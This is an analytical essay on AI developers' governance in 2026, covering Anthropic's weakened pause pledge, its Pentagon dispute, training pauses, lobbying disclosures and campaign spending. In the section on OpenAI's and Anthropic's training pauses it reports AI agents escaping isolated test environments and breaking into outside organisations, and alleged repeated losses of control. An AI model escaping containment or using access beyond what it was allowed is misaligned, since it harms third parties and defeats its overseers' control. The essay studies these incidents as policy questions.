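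Anthropic reasons that a pause slows the developer that takes it while its competitors carry on. If it is right about its rivals, keeping the pledge could have set it back a great deal and made the public little safer.

But the new condition excuses Anthropic from pausing when a pause would hurt its business most. Waiting six months does little harm to a company that is far ahead, but it may lose a company its best customers if its rivals are level with it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of AI capability and was three points behind on another. Anthropic could hardly have claimed a significant lead that month, so the policy would probably not have required it to pause, however dangerous its next model was.

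A pause would also have become more expensive as the year went on. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic's October prospectus disclosed $417 billion in future leases of computing and infrastructure. That is more than nine years of revenue at the company's average rate for the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's revenue is growing quickly, so the leases are less alarming than this comparison suggests. Still, a company that has to pay for its computers whether or not it trains on them loses more by pausing.

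It is unclear whether any of Anthropic's trustees, whom the company consults about such changes, objected. The trust did not replace directors who supported the change, though in principle it could have, so the trustees either accepted the argument or didn't think the pledge was worth a conflict with the board.

Commercial competition with rivals, rather than an order from investors, seems the most likely cause. California's SB 53 may also have played a part, because a company that kept the pledge in place and then broke it would have risked a penalty. Such a law makes promises more reliable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. There is no evidence that this motivated Anthropic.

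If the company dropped the pledge only because its rivals would not stop, it should support a rule that would make all of them stop. Whether it does is one way to judge its sincerity.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Three days after the new policy took effect, Anthropic was penalized for refusing to drop a different set of restrictions. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons.

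Negotiations failed. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, and he made the formal determination on 3 March. The determination lets the Pentagon bar both its own staff and its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for it.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

- In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on the first, a section of the law on military procurement. The judge found that the statute did not support the designation, and that it was unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.
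- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the second designation by two votes to one, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon.
- In October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to reconsider. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reported.
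- On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

Anthropic has won one case and lost the other, and the loss matters more in practice. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone involved. Unless Anthropic prevails, contractors that use Claude for federal work face legal risk and possible disruption.

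The two courts largely agreed about Anthropic's motives. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had acted without malice, but decided that the 2018 act does not require malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved. The government cited Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The majority also thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send it updates, although the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version after delivery. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have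 required the same bad intent under both statutes.

Seventeen former national security officials who served under presidents of both parties supported Anthropic's request in a brief. Hegseth announced the result four days before he made the formal determination, which they called "the hallmark of pretext", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also warned that no developer can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes might lead to the same treatment. If they are right, the next company in this position is more likely to give in.

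There is also a reasonable case against Anthropic's refusal. The Pentagon worried that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. In a democracy, elected officials and courts usually decide what the armed forces may do, rather than an unelected company. On the other hand, a supplier can normally choose what it sells, and "lawful" includes uses that Congress has not yet thought to forbid. People who want AI companies to answer to the public will disagree about whether the refusal helped.

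It is hard to estimate how much money Anthropic gave up. The contract was worth less than two days of the company's average revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing it would barely have mattered. Being excluded from contractors' work for the Pentagon could cost far more, but nobody has published an estimate. Anthropic may also have gained customers and recruits by standing up to the government. It had some bargaining power too because, according to the officials' brief, the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities.

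Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* argues that Anthropic's structure might have made the difference. On this account, Anthropic's operating company exists primarily to pursue a social mission, whereas OpenAI increasingly separates its business from its foundation's philanthropy, which began with a $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience. A company whose business is its mission would find it harder to sell its technology for uses it considers harmful.

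The timing counts against this explanation. Anthropic had the same board, trust and founders on 24 February, when it weakened the pledge, and on 27 February, when it accepted the designation rather than give in. Its structure allowed both decisions, so it cannot by itself explain either. The size and certainty of the potential losses may explain more. Anthropic could probably survive the consequences of refusing two uses of Claude, but it could have lost its place at the frontier during a pause of unknown length. The two restrictions were also specific, so abandoning them would have been obvious.

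The Pentagon dispute is nevertheless the best example of a frontier developer accepting a penalty for other people's sake. Civilians under surveillance and people whom an autonomous weapon kills by mistake are third parties in the economic sense, and Anthropic could have avoided the penalty by agreeing to the Pentagon's terms.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it withheld

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. In July, agents it was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then began a two-week pause in the training it uses to prepare its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, after further trouble with its agents, the company said it had suspended training of its most capable models and would not resume without additional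 safeguards. That month it also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not met its safety standard.

Press accounts leave it unclear what part the foundation's Safety and Security Committee played in the pauses.

The pauses do not seem to have hurt OpenAI much. A company that stops training can still sell its existing models. OpenAI's revenue reached a record in the third quarter, which included both pauses, and by November investors valued the company more highly than in May. Customers who wanted a better model had to wait several weeks, and some may have gone to Anthropic, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, less than two months after withholding GPT-6.1.

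The first cause was security, where shareholders and the public mostly wanted the same thing. A developer whose agents break into other companies faces lawsuits, angry customers and perhaps criminal investigations, so even a board that cared only about profit would want to stop and fix the problem.

A lawsuit may have added pressure. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of misleading people about the safety of ChatGPT. In September, Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri mentioned the suspension when responding to that request, according to Boursorama's *OpenAI, Google et Anthropic visés par une action en justice*. A company that has already stopped can more easily persuade a judge that an order is unnecessary. This doesn't prove the lawsuit caused the suspension, since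 OpenAI may have decided on it first.

The main dispute is whether the pauses achieved anything. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, including an escape in September after OpenAI had strengthened its security. Blanc (2026), in *L'IA va-t-elle tous nous tuer? (la suite)*, notes that no court has tested these claims. If they are accurate, the August pause was too short to fix the problem, and the company resumed training before it understood what had gone wrong.

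### Anthropic's training environments and Meta's delayed model

Anthropic had similar trouble in the summer of 2026. Its models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic then halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. It described these steps in its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

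Anthropic had dropped its unconditional pledge to pause six months earlier, so a company can evidently pause without having promised to. But the pause was small. Anthropic stopped some kinds of training, not the development of a model, and only after its models had already caused harm. It made its prospectus public eight weeks later, and another break-in before then would have been hard to explain to investors. As at OpenAI, the commercial and safety motives favored the same action.

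Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He controls the shareholder vote, so nobody at Meta could have forced him to delay the model or to release it. If safety was the reason, the delay shows that a founder with complete control can choose caution, which is part of the argument for founder control. But Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and an example of a company restraining itself supported that argument. Companies also delay software for many ordinary reasons, and outsiders cannot check how much of this delay was for safety.

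The table puts the cases side by side. The last column is a judgement, not something the companies have confirmed.

| Case | Money at stake | Formal power | Who decided | Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal, November 2023 | A business worth $86 billion | Nonprofit's board | The board, then staff and Microsoft | Altman returned and most directors left | Governance, then commerce |
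| Anthropic's pledge to pause, February 2026 | Its position against rivals | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trustees | Anthropic; the trustees' view is unclear | Pledge weakened | Commerce |
| Pentagon dispute, from February 2026 | A $200 million contract and contractors' business | Anthropic's board and managers | Anthropic | Exclusion from Pentagon work; appeal pending | Principle, perhaps also publicity |
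| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September 2026 | Training time | Altman and the board | OpenAI; the foundation's role is unclear | Training stopped, at first for two weeks | Security, perhaps also law |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Several weeks of sales | Altman and the foundation's committee | OpenAI; the committee's role is unclear | Model withheld; GPT-6.2 followed by November | Security |
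| Anthropic's training environments, summer 2026 | Training time | Anthropic's managers | Anthropic | Some training paused for several weeks | Security |
| Meta's Muse model, 2026 | Not disclosed | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Release delayed | Security or publicity |

### The AI Now Institute's comparison

*Public Good or Private Gain?*, which the AI Now Institute published on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, is the most direct attempt to find out whether corporate structure affects such decisions. Lévesque compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, a useful set because they profess almost the same mission under different legal forms.

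She describes the companies' structures, assesses their practices against their missions, and then looks for ways to enforce those missions. She can compare the three companies with one another, and OpenAI before and after its changes of legal form. If structure mattered a lot, the companies with stronger safeguards should behave differently from Google, and OpenAI's behaviour should have changed when its structure did.

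Lévesque concludes that the companies all started from the idea that AI is too important to leave to ordinary corporate incentives, but all ended up following the market, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". She attributes this to their need for capital. Anthropic, for example, had raised more than $30 billion by September 2025, including $13 billion in a single round. In *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), which announced the report, she predicts that stock market listings will further weaken the incentive to put mission above profit. She also expects listings to help outsiders, because shareholders can campaign and securities law requires listed companies to disclose more.

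OpenAI's 2023 crisis and Anthropic's weakened pledge fit her conclusion well. OpenAI's board had full legal control, but it could not make its decision last once the staff and Microsoft opposed it. Anthropic weakened its pledge after it had become expensive to keep, despite having a trust that exists to resist commercial pressure.

The Pentagon dispute fits badly with Lévesque's view. Anthropic lost a customer and risked losing many more because it refused the Pentagon's terms. A defender of her view could reply that refusing was good business, since the contract was small and a reputation for principle is valuable. It may have been, but if every costly act of restraint counts as long-term self-interest, no evidence could count against her conclusion. The word "any" in her sentence seems too strong.

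The pauses support only half of her argument. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have very different structures, yet all three slowed something down in the summer or autumn of 2026, which suggests that she is right to doubt that structure determines behaviour. But the companies moved towards caution, so they were not driven simply by the wish for more revenue. Security failures, lawsuits and bad publicity can make caution profitable for a while.

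A narrower version of her conclusion therefore seems justified. Developers have accepted costs that were small relative to their size or that also protected the company. No governance structure has yet visibly preserved a safeguard that was expensive and mostly benefited outsiders. A single clear exception would change this conclusion, such as a developer giving up a tenth of its yearly revenue because its trustees or foundation insisted.

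Lévesque did some of this work as a research fellow at AI Now in 2025, according to her CV, and many of the documents she cites date from that year or earlier. The 2026 cases therefore partly test ideas she formed before they happened. Her comparison omits xAI and Meta, so it includes no developer in which one person controls the votes. None of the cases in the table involves Google DeepMind, so they provide the least evidence about the ordinary corporation in her comparison.

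Other writers have more faith in corporate structure. An article in Lawfare argues that an ordinary benefit corporation can treat the public as a "mere pretext", and that the more complicated arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic seem more promising because another body has ultimate control. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called Anthropic's trust one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance, but told Stokel-Walker that it was also "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five people. Fan and Nguyen would require AI startups by law to have a board safety committee. OpenAI already has a similar committee in its foundation, and in 2026 the company had several emergencies in which the committee could have shown its value. OpenAI has not said what the committee did, so legislators can learn very little from these events about whether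 to make such committees compulsory.

### Why a handful of cases cannot settle the question

The seven cases are a small, non-random sample. Outsiders learn about a decision only if the company announces it, someone leaks it or a court forces its disclosure, and each route selects for a different kind of story.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer faces 100 conflicts between safety and money in a year and chooses safety in 20 of them. If outsiders hear about one in 20 of the cautious decisions and half of the others, they will know of one cautious decision and 40 incautious ones, and will conclude that the company chooses safety about 2% of the time. If the company instead announces all its cautious decisions and only one in 20 of the others leaks, outsiders will know of 20 cautious decisions and four incautious ones, and will estimate 83%, though the true rate is still 20%.

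The 2026 pauses and Meta's delay resemble the second situation, because the companies themselves described their caution and had good reason to, since legislators and judges were considering whether to restrain them. The 2023 crisis is closer to the first, since a failure that large could not stay secret. If California's allegation of more than 80 losses of control is accurate, the incidents that reached the news in 2026 were a small part of the total at one company.

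Employees can reveal some of what companies leave out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 before all his shares had vested and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He gave up money by leaving, which makes him more believable. But he kept shares in OpenAI, which he called "blood money", and promised to give their value to AI safety organisations only after people mocked him online, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). If he found it hard to part with his shares, colleagues who worry less about the technology will presumably find it harder. Coxon also spent only a few months at Anthropic, where he trained models and did not attend board meetings, so he could say little about how directors or trustees make decisions.

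Even complete information about these seven cases would not show what would have happened under a different structure. If OpenAI had been an ordinary company in 2023, its directors might never have dismissed Altman, or they might have dismissed him and kept him out by explaining the decision better to investors. OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025, but its models also became much better at hacking over the following year, so the pauses of 2026 may have had nothing to do with the new structure.

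The best natural experiment would be one in which several developers faced the same demand at the same time. The Pentagon's wish to use AI models for all lawful purposes comes close, and Bloomberg Government is right to look there for the effect of corporate structure. But some of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its direction, and the two companies also differ in their customers and finances, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

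## What lobbying and campaign spending records show

Most of the cases above became public because a company chose to announce them. Lobbying records are a better sample in one respect, because a company has to file them even when they reflect badly on it. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, an organisation that pays people to lobby the US federal government must report every quarter what it spent and on which subjects. Committees that spend money on federal elections must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission.

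### What a federal disclosure contains

Each lobbying report gives estimated spending to the nearest $10,000 and lists the subjects and often the bills discussed, the chambers and agencies contacted, and the lobbyists.

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter of that year lists seven lobbyists and more than a dozen bills. The lobbyists contacted both chambers of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The subjects include export controls, children's safety online, and "Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy", the main issue in the company's dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists $890,000 in lobbying expenses and four lobbyists, but it describes the subjects in only a few words, such as "artificial intelligence" and "copyright", and lists no bills. The law requires bill numbers as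 far as practicable. OpenAI's lobbyists may have spoken only in general terms that quarter, but an outsider learns far more from Anthropic's report.

Neither form shows whether a company supported or opposed a bill. Anthropic's entry for the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill on chip exports, reads "matters related to export controls and distillation" (distillation means training one model on another's outputs). A company could file the same entry whether it lobbied for or against the bill. The forms also do not break down spending by subject, so they do not show whether a company spent most of its budget on safety rules or on electricity for data centres.

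Lobbying disclosure forms omit a lot of influence. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least 20% of their time for that employer over three months, so a chief executive can have dinner with the president without being named on the forms. According to the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, OpenAI worked with the White House on a June 2026 executive order that set up voluntary pre-release testing. A spokesperson then confirmed that Altman would meet administration officials and members of Congress.

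The reported sums are fairly reliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, estimated in *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025) that 93% of filers could document key parts of their reports. A year later, *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) found that 22% of quarterly reports listed lobbyists who had not fully disclosed their earlier federal jobs. GAO's audits test whether filers follow the rules. Sarah Bryner of OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, told Roll Call (2022) that they do not test whether filers disclose "everything the public might think of as lobbying".

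### Quarterly spending since 2024

The table gives the total each company reported, in millions of dollars. Anthropic's figures up to early 2026 come from Legilist, which lists the company's filings. OpenAI's figures up to late 2025 come from Ithildin, an unofficial database whose total matches OpenAI's own form. Most of the other figures come from quarterly counts by the news site Axios, from Axios (2025) through *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

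| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 0.34 | 0.10 | – | – | 2+ | 0.16* |
| Q2 2024 | 0.48 | 0.15 | – | – | 2+ | 0.16* |
| Q3 2024 | 0.43 | 0.22 | – | – | 2+ | 0.16* |
| Q4 2024 | 0.51 | 0.25 | – | – | 2+ | 0.16* |
| Q1 2025 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 2.9* | 8.0 | 2.5* | 1.0* |
| Q2 2025 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 2.5* | 1.0* |
| Q3 2025 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
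| Q4 2025 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 1.0* |
| Q1 2026 | 1.02 | 1.56 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 2+ | – |
| Q2 2026 | 1.20 | 1.97 | 3.57 | 5.99 | 2.69 | 1.25 |
| Q3 2026 | 1.53 | 2.11 | – | 5.9 | 2+ | 2.15 |

Starred figures are estimates made by dividing the rest of a company's annual total evenly among the missing quarters. The 2025 totals are Bloomberg's, as reported in the newsletter item *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. "2+" means at least $2 million, which Microsoft has spent every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. A dash means these sources give no figure.

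The press reported third-quarter 2026 lobbying spending of $2.2 million for Nvidia, $2.1 million for Anthropic and $1.5 million for OpenAI. These figures are correctly rounded from the filed amounts, which the Argentine news site Infobae lists in full. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports $5.9 million for Meta.

Anthropic's quarterly lobbying spending has grown 21-fold since early 2024 and OpenAI's about 4.5-fold, while Meta's has gone up and down without a clear trend. Meta still spends almost three times as much as Anthropic, but not only on AI. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) points out that the big technology companies also lobby on privacy, digital taxes, trade and content moderation. Meta may therefore spend less on AI policy than Anthropic does, but the disclosure forms don't give enough detail to tell. The same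 problem would affect any figure for SpaceX, which has rocket and satellite businesses as well as xAI.

All these sums are small for the companies. Anthropic spent $5.64 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, equal to a little over one hour of its revenue in that period. The number of lobbyists may be a better measure of effort. Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for the six companies in the table in the second quarter of 2026, up from 307 in the first. Thirty of the 324 worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies.

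### Two accounting methods and a disputed total

A business can calculate its lobbying total in two ways. Method A uses the lobbying law's definitions, and Method C uses the tax code's, which companies need anyway because they cannot deduct lobbying costs from their taxable income. (Method B is for charities.) A company must use the same method for all four quarters of a year, according to the compliance consultancy State and Federal Communications (2022).

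Method A leaves out state lobbying and grassroots lobbying (urging the public to press legislators), as the law firm Wiley explained in *Now Is the Time to Consider Changes to the Method* (2010). Method C includes both when they concern legislation, but it counts fewer contacts with the executive branch. On matters other than legislation, it covers only contacts with White House staff, cabinet-level officials, their deputies and a few others, according to a guide by the law firm Skadden.

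Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends $2 million in a quarter.

| What the money pays for | Method A | Method C |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million on Congress, about a federal bill | Counts | Counts |
| $400,000 on assistant secretaries at the Commerce Department, about an export rule | Counts | Does not count |
| $300,000 on California legislators, about a state bill | Does not count | Counts |
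| $300,000 on advertisements asking voters to write to Congress about a bill | Does not count | Counts |
| Reported total | $1.4 million | $1.6 million |

Nvidia calculates its reported lobbying spending with a tax code method, while OpenAI and Anthropic use Method A. Because the methods differ, Nvidia's $2.15 million and Anthropic's $2.11 million are too close to show which company lobbied more.

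The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, gives a much higher figure in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), about $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together in the third quarter. Their own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the different accounting methods, but that cannot be right. The method affects the amount each company reports, but the three reported amounts add up to the same total whatever method produced them.

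POGO more likely added the reports of outside lobbying firms, which file separately for each client. By Ithildin's figures, OpenAI's own reports from late 2023 to the end of 2025 total about $5 million, and adding three outside firms brings that to about $6.95 million. POGO's finding of a 23% increase over the second quarter is further evidence. It implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, compared with $4.42 million in the companies' own filings. The gap is about $1.7 million in both quarters, as expected if it were mostly steady retainers to outside firms.

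Under official guidance, a company with its own lobbyists should include its payments to outside firms in its total. If the three companies did so, POGO's sum counts those payments twice, and $5.79 million is the more accurate figure. If they left some payments out, the correct total is between the two figures.

The same ambiguity can change the apparent growth rate. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had spent $1.8 million in the first half of that year, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). A year later, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. Spending did nearly double from the $1.18 million in the company's own filings for the first half of 2025, but it rose only 23% from the $1.8 million reported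 earlier. Similarly, the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts Anthropic's spending in the last quarter of 2025 at $1.1 million, while the company's own form shows $840,000.

### Trade associations, states and Europe

Companies also lobby through trade associations, which file under their own names. An association's total does not show how much each member contributed or which members agreed with its position. The Data Center Coalition, which represents data centre developers, spent $123,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $360,000 in the third, according to an OpenSecrets newsletter. Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, campaigns against state AI laws, according to Investor.bg's *OpenAI, Meta и Google се съпротивляват на идеята за щатска регулация*. A member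 can stay publicly neutral while its association takes a position. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, did not plan to lobby, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023).

Much of the fight over AI rules takes place in the states, each of which keeps its own lobbying register. Some of these registers are more informative than the federal one. Iowa and Massachusetts make lobbyists declare whether they support or oppose each bill. California, where four of the five frontier developers have their headquarters, does not, but it collects reports on some grassroots campaigns that federal law does not cover. Wiley's *Three Legal Considerations for Grassroots Grasstops and Public Affairs Campaigns* gives California's reporting threshold for these campaigns as $5,000. Calculating a company's total national lobbying spending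 would require combining registers that use different definitions.

The European Union's Transparency Register lists each organisation's estimated yearly lobbying costs, in broad bands, and the laws it tracks. Senior European Commission officials also publish their meetings with lobbyists, whereas American filings do not show who met whom. Germany's register goes further and has, since 2024, required lobbyists to name the legislative projects they want to influence and to upload their main written submissions. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) lists OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as registered since April 2024. An American company could easily provide all this information, since OpenAI is already subject to the German rules.

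### Election money and whose it is

Companies may not give money from their own accounts to candidates for federal office. They can set up a political action committee (PAC) that passes on employees' donations, or they can fund a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Executives and investors can also give unlimited amounts of their own money to super PACs.

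The best-funded AI political network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. That is about as much as the total spent on AI lobbying in 2025, which Bloomberg Government put at almost $130 million. The network's founding backers included Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna. It wants a single national framework instead of separate state laws. The first candidate it set out to defeat was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress.

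Anthropic funded the other side, announcing a $20 million gift in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. The gift was more than twice the roughly $9.5 million Anthropic spent on federal lobbying from the start of 2024 to September 2026. Meta set up its own committees, which concentrate on state elections, and by February 2026 had committed about $65 million to them.

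| Recipient | Source of the money | Sum | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans and others | $125 million announced for 2025 | Investors' and executives' |
| Meta's committees | Meta | About $65 million committed by February 2026 | The company's |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million in February 2026 | The company's |
| AnthroPAC | Anthropic's employees | Up to $5,000 per person per year | Employees' |

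Anthropic's PAC is small next to the company's gift to Public First Action. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that the PAC would give to both parties and rely on voluntary donations from staff. Matching the company's gift would take 4,000 employees donating the maximum.

OpenAI was not among Leading the Future's founding backers, so it would be wrong to count the network's budget as OpenAI's money. But Brockman is OpenAI's president, and his shares in the company would probably gain from the policies the network supports. He and his wife also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. Brockman's gifts are good evidence of what he wants, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI's board or foundation wants. The distinction between executive and company matters less for Elon Musk, who spent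 more than $250 million on the 2024 elections. He controls SpaceX's shareholder vote, so its board could not easily take a political position he opposed.

Totals that combine corporate money with billionaires' gifts are hard to interpret. For example, in April 2026 Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, put Big Tech campaign contributions at $653 million. A reader would have to separate the two sources before using that figure as evidence about companies.

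Election results are weak evidence of whether the money worked. In March 2026 the network that Anthropic funds backed Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who won her Democratic primary by about one percentage point. Leading the Future's network backed two candidates in Democratic primaries in Illinois, Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. Committees often choose candidates who were likely to win anyway, which improves their record without changing any result. Foushee's race was close enough that the money may have decided it, but many other factors could also have done so, including spending by other outside groups.

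### Whether spending shows direction or effect

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Anthropic's $20 million went to supporters of regulation. The music industry also spends heavily to protect copyright from AI companies, and its main trade body paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. But Steinhauser is right that most of the money is on that side. Groups that work on AI risk and civil rights typically spend low six figures a year, according to Truthout, which is less than Anthropic spends in two weeks.

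Companies reply that lobbying can also mean asking for rules. POGO acknowledges that some of them favour more oversight, and Anthropic's record since 2023 at least partly fits that description. There are also innocent reasons for spending more. Joseph Hoefer, who leads AI work at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, listed several for the Financial Times, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). The government treats AI as an export-controlled technology like semiconductors, infrastructure like energy, a military purchase and a liability problem like social media, so a developer has to deal with many more officials than an ordinary software company does.

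Either explanation could account for the same spending. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a declared expense does not show that the company got its way. Spending is decent evidence that a company cares about a subject and has become more active, but it is no evidence of which side the company took.

The effect of lobbying is harder still to measure, because companies often spend more when they are losing. Anthropic's spending rose 26% in the second quarter of 2026, to a record at the time. In June the US government used export controls to stop the release of its Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. Someone who knew only these two facts might conclude that lobbying causes regulation. The Pentagon dispute probably also increased the company's spending, since Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*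 (2026) found it among the subjects the company raised with lawmakers.

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, nevertheless thinks lobbying has worked. She told the Financial Times that the industry "lost resoundingly" when it asked Congress to block state AI laws, but that little else had changed and it had been a good quarter for the companies. She attributes the government's preference for informal signals over enforceable rules to the lobbying. She may be right, but David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser at the time, already wanted light federal rules, so the administration probably needed little persuading. Her claim would be much stronger with evidence that officials dropped a specific requirement after a company objected to it. Showing that would take drafts of the rule and records of the meetings, which American lobbying law does not require companies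 to disclose.

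## Public safety statements set against policy positions

A company's letters to legislators, registered positions on bills and public endorsements often show which side it took, while lobbying reports seldom do. Outsiders can use these records to check whether a company that warns the public about AI also supports laws that would require it to take more care.

### How to compare a statement with a position

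The comparison starts with a dated public statement specific enough to contradict. A reader can check whether a company that called for mandatory audits later opposed them, but "we care about safety" is too vague to test this way. The second step is to find a provision in an actual bill that would do what the company asked for, and the third is to find the company's letter, registered position or endorsement on that bill.

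The verdict is "consistent" if the company supported the provision or opposed the bill for reasons unrelated to it, "inconsistent" if the company opposed the provision or tried to weaken it, and "undetermined" if the documents don't show the company's view of the provision.

A comparison of a company's safety statements with its policy positions should date each one, because legislators amend bills and companies change their minds. A company may reasonably oppose a bill in July and accept a different version in August. The comparison should also mark positions that a company took only through a trade association.

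Comparing a company's safety statements with its policy positions can show whether the company is consistent, but not whether it is careful. Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion that the industry need not slow down, for example, is consistent with Meta's resistance to most of the laws discussed below. The comparison finds inconsistency only in companies that have publicly called for safety measures, so it is hardest on OpenAI and Anthropic, which have called for the most.

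### OpenAI and California's SB 1047

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that government regulation would be critical to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful models. He suggested a federal agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable models, along with safety standards and independent audits to check compliance.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. The bill would not have required them to get a licence.

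OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in a letter to State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, on 21 August 2024. The company argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle frontier safety. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. According to a different summary by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI argued that requirements such as third-party evaluations and incident reporting would hinder innovation and put American firms at a disadvantage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

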